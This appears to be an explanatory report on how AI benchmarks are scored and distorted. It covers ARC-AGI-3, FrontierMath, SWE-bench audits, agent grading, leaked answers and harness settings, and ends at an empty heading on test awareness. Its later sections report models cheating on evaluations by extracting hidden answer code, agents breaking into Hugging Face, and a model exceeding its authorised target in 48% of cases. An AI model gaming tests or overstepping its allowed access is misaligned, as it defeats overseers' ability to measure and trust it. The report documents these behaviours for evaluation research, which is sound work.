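With a baseline of 10 actions, a model that also takes 10 scores 100%. One that takes 20 scores (10/20)² = 25%, and one that takes 100 scores (10/100)² = 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. (*ARC-AGI-3* prints the formula with the cap inside the square, which would allow 132%, but its text gives 115%. *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring program, also caps the result after squaring.)

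Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level contributes 1/15 of the score and the last contributes 5/15. The total cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. A model that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. A model that completes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as people on each scores only 25%.

The count includes the actions a model uses to find out how a game works as well as those it uses to win, so trying things at random lowers its score. Reasoning does not count as an action. A model can reason for as long as its developer will pay for, and the foundation reports that cost separately. To limit its own costs, the foundation stops a model on any level where it has used five times the human number of actions. Under that rule, the model that needed 100 actions would stop at 50 and score zero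 instead of 1%.

The choice to square the efficiency ratios can change which model scores higher. In an example with two equally weighted levels, model A is as efficient as people on one level and 20% as efficient on the other, while model B is 65% as efficient on both. Averaging the plain ratios puts B ahead, by 65% to 60%, but squaring them first puts A ahead, by 52% to 42%. The foundation defends squaring by arguing that a system that needs twice as many actions as a person should not get half marks.

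The comparison with people is open to more serious objections. The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this means only that at least two of the ten members of the public who tested each game finished it. The average participant would do worse. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among people who completed it, so it leaves out those who gave up, while a model that gives up gets zero. For a fair comparison, the foundation would have to score every participant by the formula it uses for models.

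Participants in the trials received $5 for each game they solved and nothing extra for using fewer actions. They may therefore have used more actions than they needed, which would favour the models in the comparison. It is hard to say whether this effect is larger than the one that works against the models.

People can also see the screen and have often played other games. To address the difference in sight, the foundation cites an experiment in which software designed for the public games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one of them, which shows that the model could perceive that game well enough to win. It stayed at 0% on another game, and the experiment doesn't show why. Previous experience is harder to account for. Chollet's definition considers what a system already knew, but the action count covers only what happens during the game. It therefore measures how efficiently a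 player learns one new game after a lifetime of experience, for a person, or an unknown amount of training, for a model.

### Problems that nobody has solved

Unsolved problems have no answer key that could leak or contain errors, and they directly test whether AI can add to what mathematicians know. However, recognising a correct solution is difficult. UQ, an earlier benchmark, took unanswered questions from the website Stack Exchange. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) criticises it for ambiguous questions and fragile checking of answers.

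Epoch AI tried two other approaches in 2026. One, FrontierMath: Open Problems, is a collection of problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy for a program to check. One of the problems was to construct a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square table of 668 rows containing only 1 and −1, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. A computer can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows almost instantly, but nobody knew how to construct the table. In August 2026 Epoch AI provisionally credited AI with the solution, after an Anthropic researcher reported that three people and Claude had found such a matrix.

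Most important questions in mathematics ask for a general proof and do not fit this format. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* also estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution that its programs could accept, often because the object a problem asks for may not exist. If 20 of 50 problems were impossible, a perfect system would score 60%, and nobody would know that 60% was the maximum. Epoch AI publishes no percentages for this benchmark, partly because it retires each problem once someone solves it.

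The checking programs and the choice of problems have also needed correction. Epoch AI removed two problems in July 2026 because their programs might not recognise a correct solution, and others because a solution would not have been interesting enough. It can also be hard to decide who deserves credit for a solution. When people working with AI solved a problem about a symmetry structure called M23, one of them said it was practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. Epoch AI first counted this as a human solution, and in September it introduced a "human + AI" label for problems where AI was essential but did not work alone.

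FrontierMath Erdős, the second of its benchmarks, avoids several of these problems by asking for proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A solution to any of them would merit a paper in a leading journal. The model may prove or disprove each one, so a false conjecture is still a fair test. It works alone and gets one attempt, $300 and 72 hours per conjecture.

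Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, or 3%, and the others resolved none. The standard error on Astra's score is about 2 percentage points.

The budget also affects the result. Astra disproved a third conjecture in the same run, but the result did not count because it cost $405. The conjecture, from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős thought that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and Astra showed that no fraction works. In further attempts with larger budgets, which cost over $220,000 in total, Astra resolved five conjectures at least once, but two of them in only one attempt out of three.

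A model may also find a proof but be unable to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that the Lean library did not yet contain. A score of 3% may therefore considerably understate a model's mathematical ability.

A benchmark made of unsolved problems also shrinks as the problems are solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of its 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. These solutions do not amount to a benchmark score of 25%, because the solvers were not working under the benchmark's rules. None of the models tested by then had training data recent enough to include the solutions. Later models will, so Epoch AI proposes to compare models only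 on conjectures that were still open when their training data ended. Those will tend to be the ones that earlier systems found hardest, so a new model could be better than Astra and still have a lower percentage, unless Epoch AI rescores both on the same remaining problems.

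## Tests of coding and of agents that act on computers

A computer can check a repair to a program by running tests, much as Lean checks a proof, so coding is one of the easiest kinds of real work to score without an expert. But passing tests is weaker evidence than a Lean proof, because a program can pass and still be wrong in a case that no test covers. A correct program can also fail if it solves the problem in a way the tests don't allow for.

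### How SWE-bench scores a repair

One SWE-bench item concerns Django, software for building websites in Python. Someone reported that Django's login function searched the database for a user even when given no username. The human fix added two lines that make the function stop if the username or password is missing.

In every SWE-bench item, the model receives the issue and the old code, but not the human repair or the tests, and returns a patch. Here, a hidden test of the repair could attempt a login without a username and check that this triggers no database queries. Other hidden tests check that ordinary logins still work.

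Tests check each patch without anyone reading it, so testers can score hundreds of patches with little effort and usually get the same verdict each time. The weakness is that programmers wrote these tests to check one particular repair. Those programmers could also discuss details with each other, while the model has only the issue and the code.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes why the original SWE-bench understated what models could do. Some tests required details that the issue didn't mention, some issues had several reasonable readings, and some tests failed because of the operating system or the Python version. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 items, with three engineers working independently on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

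By February 2026 the best score on Verified was 80.9%, only six points higher than six months earlier. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or from faulty items, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 items that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Another team rechecked every fault the engineers reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 items (59.4%).

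In 49 of the 82, the tests were too narrow. One example comes from Pylint, a program that checks Python code. The task is to change the diagrams that an accompanying tool draws. The human-written fix happened to add a function called "get_annotation", and the hidden tests load that function by name. A model that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before the tests check what its code does.

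In another 26 items, the tests checked for changes that the description did not mention. For example, one repair to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three issues, but the benchmark item describes only one of them. Models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven items had other faults.

The 59.4% figure covers only the items OpenAI examined, which were ones a strong model often failed. Faulty tests are one reason for failing, so the figure can't be applied to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty items are 16.4% of the 500, which is a minimum for the whole set. o3 reliably solved the other 362, so their tests can be passed, but they may be too lenient. An earlier analysis found that agents had passed 5.2% of Verified items without a correct patch.

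If no model could pass the 82 faulty items in SWE-bench Verified, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best models were already close to that. Some models do pass such items, partly because their training data included the human-written fixes. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes it as a harder benchmark, released by Scale AI, with 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. Its designers wanted longer and more realistic tasks, but they still extracted them automatically from the history of existing projects. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

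In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automated filter examined the instructions, tests and model attempts for the public tasks and flagged 286 as suspect. AI agents then investigated each of those 286 tasks, with a researcher making the final judgement, and in a separate review five engineers examined each task. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, which is between the results of the two reviews.

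| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro (public tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the set | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks chosen for close review | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | 286 that the filter flagged |
| Faulty tasks | 82 | 200 (agents and researcher) or 249 (engineers) |
| Share of the reviewed tasks | 59.4% | 70% or 87% |
| Share of the whole set | At least 16.4% | 27.4% or 34.1% |

On either like-for-like comparison, reviewers found a larger share of faulty tasks in Pro, even though its published figure is lower (about 30%, against 59.4% for the other benchmark). The methods differed too much to say how much worse Pro is. The true share of faulty tasks in Pro could also be higher, because reviewers did not look closely at the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

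Models can still pass some "broken" tasks. The best score was 80.3%, but no model could score above 70% if 30% of the tasks were impossible. Models can sometimes guess or remember a missing detail, and some broken tasks are too easy. In 9.4% of the whole set, the most common problem the engineers named was weak tests, which let incomplete repairs pass. Dividing a model's score by 0.7 would therefore not correct for the broken tasks.

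The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes one person's audit of the whole set, which found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. Leaving out tasks with mainly weak tests lowers OpenAI's two figures to about 23% and 25%, so the audits roughly agree. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, had already removed Pro from its coding index in June.

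### Four ways to judge an agent's work

An agent is a model that takes a series of actions through software tools and sees the result of each one. Hidden tests of code can check a patch, but not other work an agent may produce, such as a filed expense claim or an edited video. Benchmark designers mostly choose among four methods for grading this work, and sometimes combine them.

| Method | What decides success | How good work can fail | How bad work can pass |
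|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Programs that run the agent's code or check its output | The tests require a detail that the task didn't mention | The fault is in a case that no test covers |
| Check of the final state | A script that inspects files, settings and databases afterwards | The result is acceptable, but the script's author didn't foresee it | The agent did damage that the script doesn't look for |
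| Human acceptance | A person who decides whether to use the work | The reviewer is inconsistent or unusually strict | The reviewer overlooks a fault |
| Rubric applied by a model | A model that compares the work with written criteria | The criteria are too rigid, or the model misapplies them | The criteria leave something out, or the model misses a fault |

Terminal-Bench tests agents on a wider range of jobs than SWE-bench does. The agent works in a terminal, a window for typed commands, where it may have to compile a program, train a model or configure a system. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists the main parts of each task: an instruction, an isolated computing environment, a set of tests and a reference solution. The reference solution shows that the task is possible and that at least one correct answer passes the tests.

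Terminal-Bench uses handwritten tasks, so the instructions and tests could be written to match. SWE-bench takes both from work that programmers did for other reasons. But handwritten tasks may be less realistic. *TerminalWorld* (2026), which introduces a competing benchmark, argues that tasks in existing terminal benchmarks often differ from what developers do, so a high score may not reflect competence at routine work.

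Terminal-Bench 2.0 had 89 tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* reports that version 4.0 has 66 and that each attempt is graded pass or fail. In October 2026, the best reported score was 67%, by the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

### Checking the final state of a computer

OSWorld tests agents on a complete simulated desktop computer. The agent sees the screen, moves the mouse, clicks and types. When it stops, a script checks the machine's final state to determine whether the task is done, so the agent can take any route to the result (*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, 2026). The original tasks took a person a median of about two minutes. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a version of the benchmark called OSWorld-Verified.

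*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), the successor to OSWorld, has 108 tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to claim travel expenses. It reads the company's policy, finds the right amounts among receipts, and compares them with emails and bank records. While it is working, a new email arrives that changes what it has to do. Some documents also conflict, so the agent should ask the user, played by another model, before submitting the claim.

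The scoring script tests the final state against 27 checkpoints per task on average. For criteria a script can't assess, such as whether an email suits the situation, a model answers yes-or-no questions about the result. These answers account for 11.5% of the total score.

The benchmark produces two scores. Full completion is the share of tasks on which the agent meets every checkpoint, and partial credit is the average of the points it earned across all tasks. In its best run, Opus 4.8 scored 20.6% for full completion and 54.8% for partial credit. Because the two scores can differ this much for the same work, comparing one model's partial credit with another's full completion doesn't show which model is better.

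The two scores together also reveal how far the agent got on the tasks it failed. If c is the completion rate and p the average partial credit, the average credit on unfinished tasks is

(p − c)/(1 − c).

On the tasks it did not finish, Opus 4.8 earned an average of (0.548 − 0.206)/(1 − 0.206), or about 43%, of the available credit. It therefore typically failed well short of finishing, rather than through one small mistake. GPT-5.5, which finished 13.0% of tasks and scored 49.5% overall, earned about 42% on its unfinished tasks, so Opus 4.8 was ahead mainly because it finished more tasks.

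Partial credit is useful to developers because it can show improvement before a model is able to finish many tasks. Full completion is a better guide for an office that wants to hand over its expense claims, because a claim with the wrong amount might earn most of the checkpoints and still be useless. Agents in the study often forgot a stated requirement, missed information that arrived partway through a task, guessed when they should have asked, or submitted work without checking it.

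Published results on the same tasks may also come from different set-ups. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) let its agent type commands as well as use the mouse and keyboard. It also used Qwen 3.7-Plus to play the user and judge the work, whereas *OSWorld 2.0* used Claude Sonnet 4.6. A difference between their scores could come from the agent, the extra tools, the simulated user or the judge.

A final state can pass every check in the script and still be unacceptable. *OSWorld 2.0* gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the script checks only the places along the way, a driving route could pass. The researchers looked for such loopholes before release and added separate safety checks to some tasks. In one case, an agent successfully uploaded a software project but also exposed a secret access key in one of the files.

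### An agent that earned credit for doing nothing

τ-bench tests agents as customer service staff for an airline and a shop. The agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or orders in a database. At the end, a program compares the database with the correct one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) praises this method because it leaves no room for opinion about whether the agent succeeded.

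But an unambiguous check can still reward the wrong behavior. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged. An agent that returns only empty responses also leaves it unchanged, so it gets full credit. Such an agent scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

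The GPT-4o agent was probably still more useful than the empty agent. The empty agent could pass only tasks in which nothing had to change, while the GPT-4o agent presumably made some correct bookings and lost credit elsewhere by making changes it shouldn't have. Correcting for guessing, as on a multiple-choice test, would not help here, because an agent that acts is not guaranteed the 38% that the empty agent gets.

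Zhu and colleagues based their Agentic Benchmark Checklist on two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. The empty agent's success violates this condition, because that agent has no ability to apply ticket rules. Outcome validity means that the check reports success if and only if the agent has completed the task. SWE-bench violates this condition whenever a wrong patch passes or a correct one fails.

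For benchmarks that check a final state, the checklist recommends that:

- the answer key include every state that a successful agent could reach;
- the check cover parts of the system that the agent should have left alone;
- the required change be complex enough that an agent can't produce it by trivial means.

Designers should also run a reference solution and investigate odd results in early trials, such as agents that succeed only on the hardest tasks. In the airline case, they could require evidence that the agent looked up the ticket and explained the refusal. They could also publish the empty agent's score next to the others.

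Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks, chosen partly for their popularity, and found problems with task validity in seven and with outcome validity in seven. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of the jobs. Using the checklist on CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, reduced its overestimate of agents' success by 33 percentage points.

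### Whether people would accept the work

A patch can resolve an issue and still not be ready to merge. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an early attempt to measure this gap, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The model's patches passed the hidden tests 38% of the time (95% confidence interval ±19 percentage points). METR read 15 of the patches, one per issue, and judged that none was ready to merge.

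Only four of the 15 patches had passed the hidden tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one did not correctly do what the issue required. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch acceptable. The original maintainers had taken 1.3 hours on average to do the tasks, so the patches might still have saved time. These estimates were rough, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects.

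METR's larger study of March 2026, in which maintainers rejected about half of the passing patches, used 95 issues and five models. The change from none accepted in the earlier study to about half should not be read as progress by the models, because the newer study used much smaller tasks. The human fixes averaged about 17 lines, compared with more than 500 in the earlier study. METR also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which were a fault in all four of the earlier passing patches.

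It is unclear whether the gap between tests and human judgement is growing. In the 2026 study, test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than acceptance rates, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that had been the best at their release. The size of the gap also depends on the measure used. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports METR's estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete jobs of about 50 minutes half the time when tests judged the work, and jobs of 8 minutes when maintainers did. METR considers these estimates less stable because most SWE-bench jobs are similar in length.

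METR also checked whether the hidden tests reject valid patches by asking maintainers to review 31 patches that had failed them. The maintainers found valid patches for only one of the 27 issues. This could still be consistent with OpenAI's finding that many tests rule out correct repairs, because OpenAI's engineers considered whether a correct repair could fail, while METR's maintainers judged patches that had failed, many of which may have been wrong anyway. METR's sample was also small and came from only three projects.

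Of the four methods, human acceptance is closest to the decision a project actually makes. But it is too slow and expensive to repeat for every new model, and METR's human baseline showed that maintainers can be inconsistent.

### Automating the maintainer's decision

FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, is meant to judge patches as a maintainer would, without asking a maintainer each time. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 maintainers wrote its 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. They also wrote the criteria for judging a patch and decided which were "blockers", meaning that failing one is serious enough to stop a merge. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

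Several kinds of check apply these criteria:

- Ordinary tests check whether the patch works and whether it breaks anything else.
- The grading software runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. If they pass, they don't detect the fault.
- Limits on which files and how many lines an agent may change catch unnecessary edits.
- A model reads the patch and judges qualities such as readability.
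- For some tasks, a model adapts the hidden tests to the agent's choices, such as the names of its functions. This could have prevented the problem with "get_annotation" in the Pylint item.

One task asks the agent to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was the same, so the code would pass an ordinary test. The maintainer had made this a reason to reject the change, because if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, the message would be split between two places. This might not matter to someone who only wanted a working program.

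In June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best score on the 50 hardest tasks, at 13.4%, and scored 51.8% on all 150. Version 2.0, released in October, has 132 tasks, and Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, at 46%. The 13.4% and 46% scores come from different sets of tasks, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress.

FrontierCode covers more of what maintainers care about than SWE-bench does, but outsiders have little evidence about how accurate its grading is. Lu and colleagues claim 81% fewer errors than other leading benchmarks, but elsewhere on the same page they describe the figure more narrowly, as an 81% lower rate of wrongly passing patches compared with SWE-bench Pro. Cognition made the comparison itself, and the tasks are private, which makes them less likely to leak into training data but harder to audit. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* rates the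 benchmark "Not enough info".

The maintainers wrote the criteria, but they do not review each new model's patches. A good check would be to give them a sample of patches by models and people, without saying which is which, and compare their decisions with the automatic ones.

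## What distorts a score: leaked answers, test conditions, cheating and awareness of being tested

Keeping tasks private, as Cognition does with FrontierCode, guards against leaked answers, but other things can also distort scores, even on a well-built benchmark. Leaks and cheating mostly raise scores, while poor test conditions, such as a harness that hampers the model, mostly lower them. A model that recognises a test may behave differently from usual, which can raise or lower its score.

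### Leaked answers

Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which includes public benchmarks and discussions of them. A model may then repeat an answer it has memorised. How much this contamination raises a score depends on how good the model already is. If a model could solve a share s of the items unaided and has memorised a share m of the answers, spread evenly across easy and hard items, its expected score is

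s + m(1 − s).

Suppose two models have memorized leaked answers to 20% of a test's items (m = 20%). A model that could solve 60% of the items unaided scores 68%, and one that could solve 95% scores 96%. The same leak adds eight percentage points to the weaker model's score and one to the stronger model's.

One way to detect contamination is to write new problems like the benchmark's and see whether models score lower on them. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and named their new set GSM1k. For each new problem, a writer looked at three from GSM8K and, without using a language model, wrote one that needed the same number of steps. Other people then solved the problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers dropped it if the two answers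 differed. After this check, a quality audit and a final selection to match the size of GSM8K's answers, 1,205 of the 2,108 drafts remained.

The comparison works only if the copy is as hard as the original, so Zhang and colleagues checked this. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new set may be slightly easier. Two language models trained only on data from before 2021, the year GSM8K came out, did about equally well on both sets.

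Some later models did up to 8 percentage points worse on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse in almost every size and version, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's problems tended to have larger drops (a correlation of about 0.6). This suggests that leaked items were one cause, though there may be others, such as training on many similar problems. Even the affected models had learned some arithmetic, since Phi-2 lost six points but still solved over half of the new problems.

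Zhang and colleagues suggest that either the leading models could solve the problems whether or not they had seen them, or their developers had been more careful about leaks. They favour the first explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. The best models were also scoring over 95% on GSM8K by then, so a leak could not have raised their scores much. The result is therefore good evidence that those models could do grade-school arithmetic, but it only weakly supports the idea that their training data was clean.

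Keeping questions private makes leaks less likely. Scale Labs keeps a private set of questions for Humanity's Last Exam and uses it to check whether models have overfitted to the public ones. But private questions can still leak, because testing a closed model usually means sending them to its developer's servers. Zhang and colleagues thought developers would probably not train on questions received this way, but they held back some other problems in case GSM1k leaked.

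### Private questions and the gap between open and closed models

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of several benchmarks. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to held-out tests "to prevent gaming". It reports that tests with private questions or answers made up 40% of version 4.2 and 45% of version 4.3. Version 5, released on 27 October, raised the share to 60%.

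In version 5, the best closed model's lead over the best open-weights model grew from 3 points to 12. (An open-weights model is one whose developer publishes the trained model for others to run.) Open models may have done well earlier partly because their developers trained them on public tests. But the new tests were also harder, which can widen the gap between models even if no answers have leaked.

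Leaving out problems that leading models already solve can widen the gap between models' scores. CritPt v2 is a set of 70 research-level physics problems, but the index uses only 40 of them, leaving out the 30 that seven leading models had solved in every attempt. Claude Opus 5.5, the overall leader, scores 61% on the 40, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, scores 45%. If both models solved the other 30 problems every time, the gap on the full set would be about 9 points (16 × 40/70) instead of 16.

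If leaked answers had been hiding the gap, it should be widest on the private tests. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* labels the private datasets, and four tests have enough published scores to work out how much each adds to the 12 points.

| Test | Questions | Weight in the index | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Points added to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond (from Humanity's Last Exam) | Public | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
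| Terminal-Bench-Science | Public | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Private | 15% | 46% | 28% or less | 2.7 or more |
| CritPt v2, hard problems | Private | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |

The two public tests account for about 7 of the 12 points. FrontierCode 2.0 accounts for the entire rise in the private share from 45% to 60%, since the other private tests kept their combined weight. The move to private questions can therefore explain only part of the wider gap, and harder tasks probably explain much of the rest.

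This does not rule out leaks. A public test protects against them about as well as a private one until developers have had time to train on it, and Terminal-Bench-Science was new. That argument is weaker for HLE-Diamond, because its questions are refined from an exam first published in 2025.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's results on two similar tests are harder to interpret. It has the highest score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test that was already in the index, but is far behind on Terminal-Bench-Science, which Artificial Analysis runs with the same harness. The gap could come from training aimed at the familiar test, or the model could really be strong in software and weak in science. Testing it on new tasks of the same kind and difficulty as those in Terminal-Bench 4.0 would help to distinguish these explanations.

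The size of the gap also depends on which models count as open. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet available when version 5 came out, and the best models with released weights scored 32 points, 26 behind Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reported a 6-point gap in April, on an earlier version. The figures of 6, 3 and 12 come from different sets of tests, so they don't form a trend.

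### Harnesses and effort settings

Test conditions can change a score by much more than the 8 points Zhang and colleagues found. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives Astra's best score on the benchmark's semi-private games as 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A model gets full marks in these games only if it wins in about as few actions as people need.

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to write, but not the rest of its reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, these keep its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations (compaction). ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six effort settings, which control how much a model reasons.

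| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores with the two harnesses come from different effort settings. Runs with the Provider Adapter score 36 points higher than Standard runs at max effort and 45 points higher at high effort. Effort hardly changes the scores with the Provider Adapter, partly because they are all near the ceiling. The best run with that harness also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run.

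With the Standard harness, Astra scored higher with no reasoning than with low reasoning effort. Perhaps, with no reasoning, it wrote more of its thinking in the notes the harness keeps, but the scores alone can't confirm this.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the memory problem in July. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8%. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. On the public games, keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

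OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models are better than their published scores. But ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the explanation, since they show an effect in the same direction.

After Astra's release, many reports compared its score of 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the two scores came from different harnesses and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

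Effort settings can also change a ranking. Artificial Analysis gives Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on version 5 of its index at max effort and 35 at low effort. This 23-point drop is nearly twice Opus 5.5's lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro, so at low effort it falls behind Kimi. It also falls slightly behind Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller Anthropic model that scores 36 at max effort. The max setting for Opus 5.5 costs about ten times as much per task as the low setting ($10.04 against $0.98), so the lower score may be more relevant to a company with many routine jobs.

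### What a low score shows

A high score earned fairly shows that a model can do the tasks, but a low score may only mean that the test setup didn't bring out the model's ability. Sol scored 7.8% partly because it kept losing its own reasoning, so the score understated how well it could learn unfamiliar games.

Testers can reduce this risk by raising the effort setting and trying different harnesses until the score stops improving. They may also need a version of the model that refuses fewer requests, because many scoring systems count a refusal as a failure. For its evaluation of Sol, METR (2026) received both the final version and a "railfree" version, which presumably had fewer safety restrictions. Someone may still find a better method after the score stops improving.

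The best harness depends on what the tester wants to know:

- For comparing models, a shared harness such as ARC Prize's Standard one stops a company from gaining points through better surrounding software. It can still suit some companies' models more than others, because developers train models to work with particular memory features.
- For predicting what customers will get, testers should use the developer's recommended settings and an effort level that customers would pay for.
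- For deciding whether a model is dangerous, testers need the best performance that a determined user could obtain, so they should add useful tools and allow plenty of effort.
- For comparing a model with people, both should have similar memory and tools.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run code. Astra wrote software for the games, including a maze solver and a program to predict how guards would move. The human participants had no such tools, so these runs measure the model and its tools together. The Standard harness disadvantages the model, because people can remember what they were thinking a moment ago and the model can't. The Provider Adapter seems closer to human conditions in that respect.

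### Cheating

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In June 2026 it tested Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. For example, on one task Sol extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

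METR then calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

A model's score can depend heavily on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its score is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% (four out of seven) if the tester leaves those tasks out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the three tasks honestly, and counting it as success assumes that it could have. Leaving the tasks out assumes that they were as hard as the rest. Leaving out Sol's cheating attempts also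 left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, but based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

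Undetected cheating counts as success, so even the usual method can overstate a model's ability. Testers look for cheating by checking records of what the model did and, where they have access, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's raw chain of thought.

METR believes that the wording of instructions affects how often models cheat, so testers can start there to prevent it. They can also protect the grading software. Artificial Analysis, for example, grades Terminal-Bench tasks in a separate environment from the one where the agent works. For FrontierCode, a program scans the record of each attempt, and the attempt scores zero if the program finds that the agent looked up the solution.

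Cheating is also evidence of a model's propensities. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task will go beyond what it is allowed to do. OpenAI reports that Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in none. Astra may be better behaved, or it may have been more likely to recognise the test.

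### Awareness of being tested

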